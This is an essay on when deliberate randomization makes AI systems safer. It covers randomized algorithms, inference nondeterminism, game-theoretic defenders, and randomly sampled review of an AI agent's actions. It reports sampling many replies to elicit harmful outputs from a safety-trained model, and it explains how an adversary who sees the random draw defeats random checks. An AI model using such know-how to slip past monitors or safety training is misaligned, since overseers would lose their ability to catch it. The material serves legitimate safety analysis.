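# Deliberate Randomization in AI Safety: When It Is Needed and When It Can Be Removed

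## What it means for a safety measure to use randomness

A safety measure uses randomness when someone deliberately builds a random choice into a system and expects this to make the system safer. For example, a company that runs an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as sending emails or editing code) may have people review a random sample of the agent's actions because nobody has time to review them all. An image classifier may label many randomly altered copies of a picture and report the most common label. An agent may choose its next action at random from a set of acceptable ones instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Researchers disagree about when randomness makes a system safer and whether a system without it could achieve the same result.

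In computer science, a deterministic rule always gives the same output for the same input. A randomized rule takes a string of random bits as a second input. Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*, writes it as M(x, r), where x is the problem and r the bits. Karp (1991), in *An introduction to randomized algorithms*, observes that drawing r amounts to picking one deterministic rule out of a large collection, so a randomized rule is a probability distribution over deterministic ones. In game theory, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions that a player chooses in advance and then draws from.

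### Chance by design, ignorance and noise

People also use the language of probability when nobody has made a random choice. Aspnes illustrates the difference with a version of the card game Find the Lady. A dealer lays three cards face down, one of them the queen. The player pays a dollar for each card turned over and collects two dollars on finding the queen. A player who always goes from left to right loses a dollar per round to a dealer who notices the habit and puts the queen last. If the queen is equally likely to be in each position, the same player turns over two cards on average and breaks even, but this assumes something about how the dealer behaves. A player who privately shuffles the order before each round breaks even on average wherever the dealer puts the queen.

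Both calculations give zero, but for different reasons. One uses a probability that describes the player's ignorance, and the dealer can make it false, while the other uses the probability of a draw that the player controls. A developer who says that attackers will probably not think of a certain trick is relying on a hopeful guess, like the left-to-right player.

Computers also produce unintended variation. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a list of scored candidates. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices across those candidates. At temperature zero, it should always choose the top candidate, so the same question should always get the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large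 open model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. A busy server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last bit is enough to swap their ranking. After Thinking Machines rewrote the software to add in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

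A safety case cannot rely on this kind of noise. Nobody chose the split of 992 to 8, a different server load could change it, and anyone who sends requests to the server can partly influence that load. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other sources of variation for AI agents, such as web pages and databases that change between runs. Fixing the random bits makes the token draws repeatable but does not remove the other sources of variation. The practical difference with deliberate randomness is that the designer knows the distribution and can therefore prove things about it.

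### Four jobs

The most familiar use of randomness is to hide a choice from an opponent. If a ticket inspector boards the same train every Tuesday, fare dodgers will learn to avoid it. Rolling a die each morning to choose the train prevents this, because fare dodgers can't predict the roll even if they know about the die. Karp describes randomized algorithms this way, as one player in a game where the other player picks the input that will cause the most trouble.

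Randomness can also average out irregularities, even when there is no opponent. For example, suppose a printer with only black ink has to print a patch of 40% grey. If it rounds every dot to the nearer of black and white, the whole patch comes out white. If it adds random noise before rounding, about 40% of the dots come out black and the patch looks grey from a distance, though each dot is, if anything, slightly less accurate than before. Randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by the most common answer over many noisy copies of it, makes a similar tradeoff.

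Randomness can limit how likely any single action is. A teacher who draws one name from a hat of thirty will call on any given pupil with probability one in thirty, even if the teacher has a grudge or a mistaken theory about who has done the reading. The drawback is that a correct theory has no effect either. A quantilizer, an agent that draws at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, is a compromise between ignoring such a theory and relying on it entirely.

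The last use of randomness is to estimate a quantity from a sample, as a pollster does with a thousand voters. Drawing the sample at random stops anyone, including the pollster, from steering it towards convenient people, but does not guarantee that it is representative. Aspnes points out that a pollster with an unrepresentative sample cannot tell that it is unrepresentative without already knowing the answer.

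### Three kinds of promise

"This system is safe" can mean that nothing bad happens on any run, that the harm is small on average, or that a bad event has a small probability. Engineers who use reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error, have had to distinguish these meanings. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) cites surveys that distinguish between limits on expected cost, limits on the chance of a violation, and limits that hold "almost surely", meaning with probability one.

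Suppose a purchasing agent sometimes wastes money, and its owner wants three things: no run wastes more than $10, the average waste is at most $1, and at most 1% of runs waste more than $5. Each agent below meets two of these demands and fails the other.

| Waste per run | Never above $10 | Average at most $1 | Above $5 in at most 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 every time | Kept | Broken ($2) | Kept (0%) |
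| $8 in 10% of runs, otherwise nothing | Kept | Kept ($0.80) | Broken (10%) |
| $500 in 0.1% of runs, otherwise nothing | Broken | Kept ($0.50) | Kept (0.1%) |

The promises are related. If waste is never negative and averages at most $1, then by Markov's inequality at most a fifth of runs can waste $5 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average over $1. But a fifth is still far more than 1%. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a policy with a low expected cost can still have a real chance of an unsafe run, so the paper limits that chance directly.

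Guarantees used in practice often combine a high-probability bound with a bound on an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for robots that learn while they operate, and proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays under a limit in every episode of training. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, the actual cost of a single episode can exceed it without contradicting the theorem.

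Randomized methods also differ in what they guarantee. When the sorting method QuickSort picks its dividing elements at random, it gives a correct result on every run, and only its running time varies. Aspnes contrasts it with a quick test of whether two long algebraic formulas are the same polynomial, which plugs a random number into both and compares the results. That test always finishes on time but can be wrong, and it gives no sign when it is. Two different polynomials of degree 5 agree at no more than five values, so if the tester draws from 1,000 numbers, the chance of wrongly judging them the same is at most 0.5%. This is a worst-case guarantee because the only randomness is in the tester's draw, so the bound holds for every pair of such polynomials, including a pair picked by an adversary.

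### From one try to many

A small probability of failure on one run says little until one knows how many runs there will be. Let p be the chance that a single try fails. The try succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of some tells nothing about the others, the chances of success multiply, and all n tries succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

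1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001 this gives:

| Tries (n) | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

A test of 100 queries will miss a one-in-a-thousand fault about nine times out of ten, and a deployment of 10,000 queries will almost certainly encounter it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that developers typically test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release them to answer billions a day. Since some queries are riskier than others, their formula gives each query its own probability of failure, p. It multiplies together the values of 1 − p for all the queries and subtracts the product from 1 to get the chance of at least one failure.

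Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show the effect on real models. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with safety training. When the model answered each request once, always taking the top-ranked token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% got at least one. Sampling that many replies takes a lot of compute, so the team also found a way to use fewer. They sample from a modified copy of the model that often gives harmful replies, then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the copy. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand.

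The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues note that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, give an average of one harmful output a day. Their footnote treats this 1 as an approximation to the probability of at least one harmful output a day, but it is a poor one, since the formula gives about 63%. Multiplying n by p approximates this probability well only when the product is small.

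Everything above depends on independence. Aspnes illustrates this with two fair coins. If the coins are independent, both land heads a quarter of the time. If the "two" coins are really one coin counted twice, the figure is a half, and if they are welded together so that they always land opposite ways, it is zero. The same applies to failures. Suppose 100 copies of an agent all use a single shared draw, which is bad with probability 0.001. The chance of any failure is then 0.1%, compared with 9.5% for independent draws, but if one copy fails, all 100 fail at once. The average number of failures is 0.1 in both cases. If we know only that each try fails with probability 0.001, we can say only that the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is between 0.1% and 10%.

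The multiplication can also help the defender. If an inspector independently checks each action with probability 0.001 and recognizes any violation they check, someone who breaks the rules 10,000 times will almost certainly be caught, while someone who needs to break them only once has a 0.1% chance of being caught.

### Knowing the rule and knowing the draw

An opponent may know exactly how a defence works and still not know what it will do next. In Find the Lady, the dealer gains nothing from hearing that the player plans to shuffle, but wins a dollar every round if they see the shuffled order before placing the queen. The polynomial test fails in the same way. An enemy who knows that the next number will be 11 can easily submit two different polynomials that agree at 11, and the 0.5% guarantee no longer holds.

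The main question is whether the opponent learns the draw before or after making a move. An adaptive opponent chooses each move after seeing the defender's rule, its past outputs, or both. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes a version in which the opponent sees every past coin flip, including those a computer has kept private, but cannot predict the next one. When a group of n computers must agree on a common value, such an opponent can force any randomized method to take a number of steps that grows with the square of n. Much faster methods often exist against less informed opponents.

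*The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) studies programs that summarize a long stream of data in a small memory. Some of these programs withstand an opponent who sees only their outputs but fail against one who can also read their memory. Randomness can still help against the second kind of opponent. For finding the most frequent items, the paper gives a randomized method that beats the best deterministic one on long streams, even when the opponent reads the memory at every step. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) explains that in this model the program may draw fresh random bits for each new item, and the opponent sees them only after the program has used them. If the opponent also knew future draws, the randomized program would be no better than a deterministic one.

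A company that publishes an AI model and its sampling code has revealed the rule. It can still keep the draws secret as long as it protects the seed, the short input from which a pseudorandom generator computes a long random-looking sequence.

### Five views of deliberate randomness

Some writers hold that randomness never improves on careful choice, because at least one option in any random draw must do as well as the draw does on average, and a good enough thinker would pick that option. Others answer that an opponent who adapts will work out the pick too, so the defender's only protection is a draw the opponent cannot foresee. Another argument is that randomness guards against the defender's own errors, because when an AI agent pursues a badly specified goal, choosing at random among reasonable actions limits the probability of disastrous ones. Researchers on image classifiers value noise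 because averaging over it lets them prove that no small change to a picture can alter the answer. Still others argue that randomness weakens a defence, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one bad draw.

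## The case that randomness never improves on careful choice

The physicist E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003) has a section titled "The folly of randomization". Jaynes claims in the book that for any randomized way of doing something, there is a nonrandomized way that gets better results from the same data but "requires more thinking" (quoted in Icard, 2019, *Why Be Random?*).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, defended the same view in two blog posts. In *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a lock with 160,000 combinations, each made of four numbers with 20 options apiece. A program that keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it. Entering random combinations will eventually work, but it is an improvement only because the first program was so bad. If every combination is equally likely, random guessing takes 160,000 tries on average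 because it repeats combinations, while trying them in order takes about 80,000. Yudkowsky concludes that adding noise improves a method only if some step does worse than random, and that anyone who finds that step should be able to fix it without noise.

### The averaging argument

The general argument needs very little mathematics. Suppose an agent draws one of k actions, with probabilities r1, r2, …, rk that add up to 1. Let u1, u2, …, uk be the expected utilities of the actions, meaning the value of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The expected utility of the draw is

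r1·u1 + r2·u2 + … + rk·uk

Replacing every u in this sum with the largest u can't lower the sum, and because the probabilities add up to 1, the new sum equals the largest u. So the best single action does at least as well as the draw. It does strictly better unless all the actions the agent might draw have the same u.

Icard's example is a driver who approaches a stop sign at an empty intersection. Suppose the driver loses 1.1 units by stopping, through time and wear on the car, and 20 units if fined, and there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching. Driving through loses 2 units on average, so stopping is better. Tossing a coin to decide loses 1.55 on average, which is worse than stopping. If the chance were 5%, driving through would lose 1 on average and be better than both stopping and tossing the coin.

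The proof assumes that the agent has probabilities for the possible states of the world and cares about the average result on a single scale of value. It also assumes that the world doesn't respond differently to an action because the agent drew it at random, and that the agent can carry out the best action without the draw. Every serious reply to Jaynes and Yudkowsky either rejects one of these assumptions or points out that meeting it takes too much work.

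### A proof that seems to show the opposite

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tests the principle on a hard case, a well-known prediction method whose randomized version has a provably better guarantee. *Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) explains both versions using a forecaster who predicts each morning whether a share price will rise or fall. The forecaster can consult n experts but knows nothing about which are good.

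Each expert starts with a weight of 1. Every morning the forecaster adds up the weights of the experts who predict a rise, does the same for those who predict a fall, and predicts the outcome with the larger total. Every evening the forecaster halves the weight of each expert who was wrong.

Let m be the number of mistakes that the best expert makes and M the number that the forecaster makes. When the forecaster is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. The total starts at n, so after M mistakes it is at most n(3/4)^M. It must also be at least as large as the best expert's own weight, which is (1/2)^m. Therefore

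(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M

and taking logarithms gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log2 n).

The randomized version treats the weights as probabilities. If three quarters of the weight is on a rise, the forecaster predicts a rise with probability 75% and a fall with probability 25%. Let F be the share of the weight that is on the wrong side on a given day. The chance of a mistake that day is then F, and the evening's halving multiplies the total weight by 1 − F/2, which is never more than e^(−F/2). Adding up F over all the days gives the expected number of mistakes, E, so the final total is at most n·e^(−E/2). Comparing this with the best expert's weight, as before, gives

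(1/2)^m ≤ n·e^(−E/2)

which rearranges to E ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the deterministic bound is 2.41 × (20 + 4), or about 58 mistakes. The randomized bound is 1.39 × 20 + 2 × 2.77, or about 33, but it limits only the average over the forecaster's random draws, while the deterministic bound holds on every run.

The improvement comes from close votes. If 51% of the weight is on the wrong side, the deterministic forecaster is certain to be wrong, and the total weight falls by only about a quarter. The randomized forecaster is wrong with probability 51%.

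### Giving the opponent a copy of the draws

Yudkowsky found this result suspicious because the randomized forecaster seems to throw knowledge away. Suppose 70% of the cards in a shuffled deck are blue and the rest are red. Always betting on blue wins 70% of the time, while betting on blue 70% of the time and red the other 30% wins only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Predicting in proportion to the experts' weights looks like the same mistake.

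Yudkowsky attributes the difference to the requirement that both bounds hold for every possible sequence of prices, including one chosen by an opponent who has studied the forecaster's method. The opponent can work out a deterministic forecaster's next prediction but not the result of a random draw. To show that this accounts for the whole difference, he imagines recording a string of random bits from a quantum device and giving a copy to both the forecaster and the opponent. The forecaster makes the same predictions as before, but the better bound no longer holds.

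For example, suppose one of the 16 experts always predicts a rise and another always predicts a fall. Each day for 40 days, the opponent looks up the forecaster's next prediction and makes the price do the opposite, so the forecaster is wrong all 40 times. One of those two experts must have been wrong at most 20 times, so under the randomized bound, a randomized forecaster would have averaged no more than about 33 mistakes.

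The same example also shows that the randomized guarantee is a real improvement. The opponent can predict any deterministic forecaster, and can therefore force 40 mistakes while the best expert makes at most 20. So no deterministic method can guarantee 33, as the randomized method does provided that the opponent doesn't see each draw before setting the price. Yudkowsky rightly warns that, in general, comparing two upper bounds does not tell us which method is better, since someone might later find a proof that lowers the 58, but in this example no proof could lower it below 40.

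Yudkowsky predicts that the deterministic version will do better than the randomized one in a non-adversarial market, as long as some experts beat chance. One reader simulated this with experts who made mistakes independently, and reported in the comments that the randomized version did worse on average. Both versions made far fewer mistakes than their bounds allow.

Yudkowsky accepts that randomness is useful against a clever opponent. In rock-paper-scissors against someone smarter who knows how you choose your moves, any predictable method will lose, and random play wins a third of the time. He makes the same exception for cryptographers. In his view, randomness in these cases only stops the opponent's cleverness from having an effect and doesn't make the player cleverer. One commenter summarized his position as "Randomness is like poison", in that it can benefit you if you use it on someone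 else.

He calls such occasions rare, which is harder to defend. In *The Power of Noise*, a long reply to the debate, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2014) points out that the opponent doesn't need to be a superintelligence. Anyone who is losing at rock-paper-scissors to a slightly better player should start choosing at random. The minimax theorem in game theory describes how much a random strategy can guarantee in such games.

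### Aaronson: nobody knows the inputs

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson answered Yudkowsky in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. He accepted the averaging argument for cases where we know how likely each input is, but objected that programmers usually don't know this.

His main example is a string of n bits, exactly a quarter of which are 1s. The 1s are either all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. A deterministic program may have to read n/4 + 1 bits before it finds a 1, which is 250,001 bits if the string has a million. A program that reads random positions has a one-in-four chance of finding a 1 each time, so it needs four reads on average, wherever the 1s are.

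Several commenters objected that this compares a worst case with an average. If the 1s were placed at random, a program that checked positions in a fixed order would also finish quickly. This is true, but the randomized program is fast without that assumption.

The averaging argument does not apply to worst cases. Suppose method A takes 1 minute on the first input and 9 minutes on the second, while method B takes 9 minutes on the first and 1 minute on the second. Each method has a worst case of 9 minutes, but choosing between them by coin toss takes 5 minutes on average on either input. The coin toss therefore guarantees a better average time than either method when we don't know how likely each input is, although A or B would do at least as well if we did.

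Yudkowsky replied that once you know your probability distribution, you should use it rather than prepare for the worst case. He added that an environment too regular to treat as random probably has regularities worth exploiting. Aaronson called the condition of knowing the distribution "an enormous 'once'", because programmers typically have only a vague idea of what inputs their programs will receive.

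Sorting shows that a fixed rule can perform badly even when nobody is trying to defeat it. A simple version of QuickSort always uses the first item in the list as its dividing element, and it is slowest when the list is already in order, as is often the case. For 1,000 items, this version makes 499,500 comparisons on such a list, while choosing the dividing elements at random takes about 11,000 on average. A programmer who notices the problem can use the middle item instead, as Jaynes would recommend, but then some other lists will be slow to sort.

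A defender of the averaging argument can say that someone who knows nothing about the input should still assign it probabilities. A later commenter explained that these probabilities are hard to choose. The obvious choice is to treat every bit as a fair coin toss, but that is a strong claim that the data contain no patterns. It makes a run of 1,000 zeros less likely than one in 10^300, and real files often contain such runs.

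In his reply, Aaronson therefore rejects the assumption that the agent has usable probabilities. In his example, randomness reduces the number of bits the program must read. Whether randomness makes whole computations much faster is a separate question, known as P versus BPP.

### Steinhardt: trials, software and a sale

Steinhardt calls the averaging argument "pretty iron-clad" for anyone who has a full set of probabilities and then gives examples in which people lack one or in which it does not settle the matter.

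One of them is the randomized controlled trial. To find out whether a job training programme raises earnings, researchers assign applicants to it at random and compare their later earnings with those of the other applicants. If they assigned people in any other way, the method of assignment might be related to something else that affects earnings, such as motivation. To avoid this without randomness, researchers would have to list and model every such factor, and they often run trials because they know little about the subject.

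Icard explains how a supporter of the averaging argument would respond. Suppose only one characteristic matters, and two of the four participants have it. The best design puts one of those two in each group, but a random split into pairs puts them together a third of the time. So researchers should balance every factor they know about. Most people on either side of the debate agree with that, but they disagree about the factors nobody has thought of.

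Here the answer depends on what the trial is for. Icard borrows a distinction between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. A researcher who only wants to learn, and who could in principle think of all the relevant factors, randomizes to save effort. Jaynes already granted that avoiding randomness takes more thought. But a company running a trial to convince a regulator faces someone who may suspect it of picking healthier patients for its drug. The regulator will respond differently to the same assignment depending on whether it was random. This breaks the assumption that the way an agent makes a choice doesn't affect how the world responds to it.

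Steinhardt's argument resembles Aaronson's but adds a practical point about software built from reusable components. If a component works well only when its inputs follow a certain distribution, nobody can check that condition by looking at a single input. And if program A calls B, which calls C, such a condition on C's inputs usually forces B to place a similar condition on what it receives from A. A component with a worst-case guarantee avoids both problems. Part of the benefit is convenience, because a programmer with unlimited time could model the whole system. But a component that has to work for future users has no fixed distribution of inputs to model, so the assumption of known probabilities also fails.

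In another example, a seller values an object at $800 and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500, so no ordinary sale is possible. Steinhardt suggests that the buyer pay $450 for a 50% chance of getting the object. The buyer gains $50 on average (half of $1,000, minus $450), and so does the seller ($450, minus half of $800).

The averaging argument still holds for each person separately. The buyer would prefer to pay $450 and get the object for certain, for a gain of $550. The seller would prefer to take the $450 and keep the object. The argument even holds for their combined gain, which is $200 from a certain sale at $450 and only $100 from the lottery. But the seller would lose $350 in that sale and would refuse it. The assumption of a single scale of value fails because two people with different interests both have to agree.

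The sale doesn't need a random device. As Steinhardt notes, the buyer and seller could bet on any event that both consider 50% likely, but they may not want to reveal their beliefs, or may not trust each other's reports. A loan of $300 would also solve the problem, because the buyer could then pay the seller's minimum price.

### The absent-minded driver

The absent-minded driver is a cleaner test because it involves only one person and no uncertainty about the road. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe someone in a bar planning the drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look identical, and the driver knows that on reaching one they will not remember whether they have already passed the other.

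A deterministic plan has to give the same instruction at both intersections. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, so the best deterministic plan is to continue both times and end up at the motel.

Now suppose that the driver makes a fresh random choice at each intersection and continues with probability p. The chance of getting home is p(1 − p), and the chance of reaching the motel is p². The expected value is

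4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

A coin toss (p = 1/2) gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives 4/3. The driver then ends up in the dangerous area a third of the time, gets home two ninths of the time and reaches the motel four ninths of the time.

It matters when the driver makes the draw. A single coin toss in the bar, to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", yields only the average of 0 and 1, so the averaging argument applies. If the driver instead makes a new draw at each intersection, they can continue at the first and exit at the second, which no deterministic plan allows.

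The averaging argument correctly implies that some fixed sequence of moves, here continuing and then exiting, does at least as well as the random plan. That sequence is worth 4, but the driver can't follow it without knowing which intersection this is. This violates the argument's assumption that the agent can carry out the best member of the mixture. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that fresh draws can help only when the agent forgets in this way. If a decision-maker can always tell an earlier decision point from a later one on the same path, some deterministic plan does at least as well as any random one.

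With a memory aid, the driver would not need to randomize. The driver could follow the rule "if there is a coin on the dashboard, exit; if not, put one there and continue". This deterministic rule yields 4 every time, three times as much as the best random plan. Piccione and Rubinstein explicitly exclude such devices from their problem.

The example is better known for a puzzle about what the driver should think on reaching an intersection. A driver who plans always to continue will pass both intersections, and on reaching one may reason that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth 2 on average, more than the motel. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this a paradox, since the driver wants to abandon the best plan without learning anything new. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency, and Gilboa, in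 *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues for describing the problem so that each intersection is a separate decision. The dispute does not affect the comparison between 1 and 4/3, which the driver can make before leaving the bar.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a similar problem for two identical copies of a program. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating, and both score 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Deterministic copies always make the same choice and score 0. If each tosses its own coin, they score 1/2 on average. The coins help even though there is no opponent, since both copies always get the same score. Giving the copies different serial numbers would let them score 1 every time without a coin.

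Icard argues that limited memory is a general reason to randomize, because it affects every real agent. In one of his examples, the driver from earlier meets 35 stop signs. The chance that an officer is present and the size of the fine are the same as before, but each stop increases the total wear on the car by 10%, so K stops cost 1.1^K in total.

| Plan | Needs a count of past stops? | Expected cost |
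|---|---|---|
| Drive through every sign | No | 70.0 |
| Stop at every sign | No | 28.1 |
| Drive through each sign with probability 0.1 | No | 27.4 |
| Stop at 32 signs and drive through 3 | Yes | 27.1 |

A driver who can't keep count does better with the random plan than with either deterministic plan, but would do better still if they could keep count.

The benefit of randomness can be much larger in learning. Icard describes a machine that watches coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, with each equally likely at the start. The machine has only two memory states, one for each guess. The best deterministic version guesses 99% until it sees a tail, then guesses 90% from then on. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but barely better than chance by 500, because by then even the 99% coin has almost certainly produced a tail. The best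 randomized version has about a 3% chance of returning to the 99% guess each time it sees a head. From a few dozen tosses onward, it is right at least 77% of the time. A machine with enough memory to count the tails could do well here without random choices, but Icard reports the same pattern for machines with any fixed number of memory states.

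## The case that an opponent who adapts makes randomness necessary

The averaging argument assumes that the world doesn't respond to how an agent chooses. That assumption fails when an attacker studies a defender, and even Yudkowsky accepts that randomness helps then. Game theory lets us calculate how much it helps.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets, the first worth 3 and the second worth 1. The attacker picks a target and gets its full value if it is unguarded, or nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The attacker may know the defender's habits but can't see where the guard is today.

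If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker takes the second and gets 1. If the guard always stands at the second, the attacker takes the first and gets 3. The guard's best fixed choice is therefore the first target, which still gives the attacker 1.

Now suppose the defender makes a fresh draw each day and guards the first target with probability p. An attack on the first target succeeds with probability 1 − p, so it is worth 3(1 − p) on average. An attack on the second succeeds with probability p, so it is worth p. As p rises, the first attack gets worse for the attacker and the second gets better. The attacker will choose the better of the two, so the defender does best to make them equal:

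3(1 − p) = p

3 = 4p

p = 3/4

Each attack is then worth 0.75 on average, which is less than the 1 that the best fixed choice concedes.

The attacker can also randomize, attacking the first target with probability q. The attacker then gets 1 − q on average if the guard is at the first target, and 3q if the guard is at the second. Both equal 0.75 when q = 1/4. An attacker who uses this value of q gets 0.75 on average whatever the defender does, so no defence can guarantee a lower figure.

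Randomizing lowers only the average loss, from 1 to 0.75. If the guard always stays at the first target, the defender never loses more than 1 in a day, while under the random plan the defender loses 3 on a quarter of the days when the attacker goes for the first target. A defender who could not survive a loss of 3 should use the fixed plan.

### The minimax theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations always meet. His minimax theorem applies to games with two players, finitely many actions and exactly opposed interests, so that one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Let L(i, j) be the defender's loss when the defender takes action i and the attacker takes action j. Let x and y be their mixed strategies, so that x_i and y_j are the probabilities of those actions. Then there is a number V, the value of the game, such that

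min_x max_y Σ x_i·y_j·L(i, j) = V = max_y min_x Σ x_i·y_j·L(i, j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions. On the left, the defender chooses x first, and the attacker responds knowing x. On the right, the attacker chooses first.

Without randomness, it usually matters who goes first. In the example, the defender loses 1 if they must reveal a fixed choice first, and nothing if they see the attacker's choice first. Karlin and Peres (2015) emphasize in *Game Theory, Alive* that mixed strategies remove this difference. By randomizing, the defender can keep the average loss to at most V against every attacker, including one who knows x, though V itself may be large.

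The theorem also doesn't imply that the defender has to randomize. Suppose the guard stops only half of the attacks at the first target. If the defender always guards that target, they lose 1.5 on average when the attacker chooses it and 1 when the attacker chooses the second. The attacker prefers the first target even when it is guarded, so hiding the guard's position achieves nothing. Moving the guard to the second target some of the time would only make the first easier to attack. Karlin and Peres call a pair of fixed choices like this, always guarding the first target and always attacking it, a saddle point, and they recommend looking for one before trying anything more complicated.

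Anyone who needs to randomize still has to work out the probabilities. In another of their examples, a submarine occupies two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid, and a bomber who can't see it drops one bomb. A submarine that knows the target square can always avoid it. A bomber who picks any of the nine squares with equal probability hits two times in nine, or about 22%. But every pair of adjacent squares includes exactly one of the four squares in the middle of a side, so a bomber who picks among only those four with equal probability hits 25% of the time, wherever the submarine is.

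### Publishing the probabilities

The figure of 0.75 already allows for an attacker who knows p, so the defender loses nothing by announcing that the guard will be at the first target 75% of the time. But the defender has to hide each day's draw. An attacker who sees the guard's position before attacking gets 1 on three quarters of the days and 3 on the rest, an average of 1.5, which is worse for the defender than never randomizing.

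The order of events matters. The defender announces the probabilities, the attacker studies them, the defender makes the draw in private, and the attacker picks a target without knowing the result. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from randomly choosing a fixed action to commit to. In the second case the follower sees the result of the draw before moving, so randomizing gives the leader no advantage over picking the best fixed action.

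In a zero-sum game, committing to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts. It can help when the players' interests are only partly opposed. The numbers in one of Conitzer's examples fit a teacher who wants a pupil to study but dislikes marking quizzes:

| | Pupil relaxes | Pupil studies |
|---|---|---|
| No quiz | Teacher 1, pupil 1 | Teacher 3, pupil 0 |
| Quiz | Teacher 0, pupil 0 | Teacher 2, pupil 1 |

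Whatever the pupil does, the teacher scores 1 more by not setting a quiz. A pupil who realizes this expects no quiz and relaxes, so the teacher scores 1. If the teacher commits to a quiz every time, the pupil studies and the teacher scores 2. If the teacher commits to a quiz with probability 51%, the pupil still does slightly better by studying, and the teacher averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the same game without commitment.

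The teacher has to keep the promise, even though breaking it becomes tempting once the pupil has studied. The pupil also has to know the probability. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the ideal commitment can do badly when the follower has to infer it from a limited number of past moves. If each of 20 lessons has a 51% chance of a quiz, there is about a 38% chance that fewer than half have one, and a pupil who goes by that record will stop studying. Raising the probability to 70% cuts this chance to about 2%, and the teacher still averages 2.3 when the pupil studies. The guard's 75% doesn't need such a margin because it limits the average loss whatever the attacker believes.

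Sometimes the defender doesn't know whether the attacker has been watching. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, studied games in which guards protect a set of targets and the attacker hits one. They proved that the best strategy to commit to is often also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who can't observe it, meaning that the defender has no reason to change it as long as the attacker doesn't change theirs. The proof requires that any guard who can cover several targets is free to cover only some of them. Air marshals don't meet this condition because they have to fly complete round trips. In simulated games without the condition, the result almost always held, but it failed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

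### Three classes of opponent

Computer scientists have a more detailed account of what an opponent might see. An online algorithm has to answer each request before it sees the next one. In the standard example, a computer's fast memory holds K pages of data. When a program asks for a page that isn't there, the computer fetches it and removes another to make room. Researchers compare the number of fetches with the fewest possible for someone who knew every request in advance. An algorithm has a competitive ratio of c if its number of fetches is never more than c times that minimum, plus a constant.

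If the algorithm is deterministic and there are K + 1 pages, an opponent can always request the one page missing from the cache, so every request causes a fetch. Someone who knew all the requests in advance could follow the rule described in *Online algorithms*, throwing out the page whose next request is furthest away, and would fetch at most once every K requests. So no deterministic algorithm can have a ratio below K.

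*On the power of randomization in online algorithms* (Ben-David, Karp and colleagues, 1990) distinguishes three opponents who might make the requests. Each knows the algorithm and must handle the same requests, and the paper compares the algorithm's cost with the opponent's.

| Opponent | Sees the algorithm's past answers? | When the opponent handles the requests |
|---|---|---|
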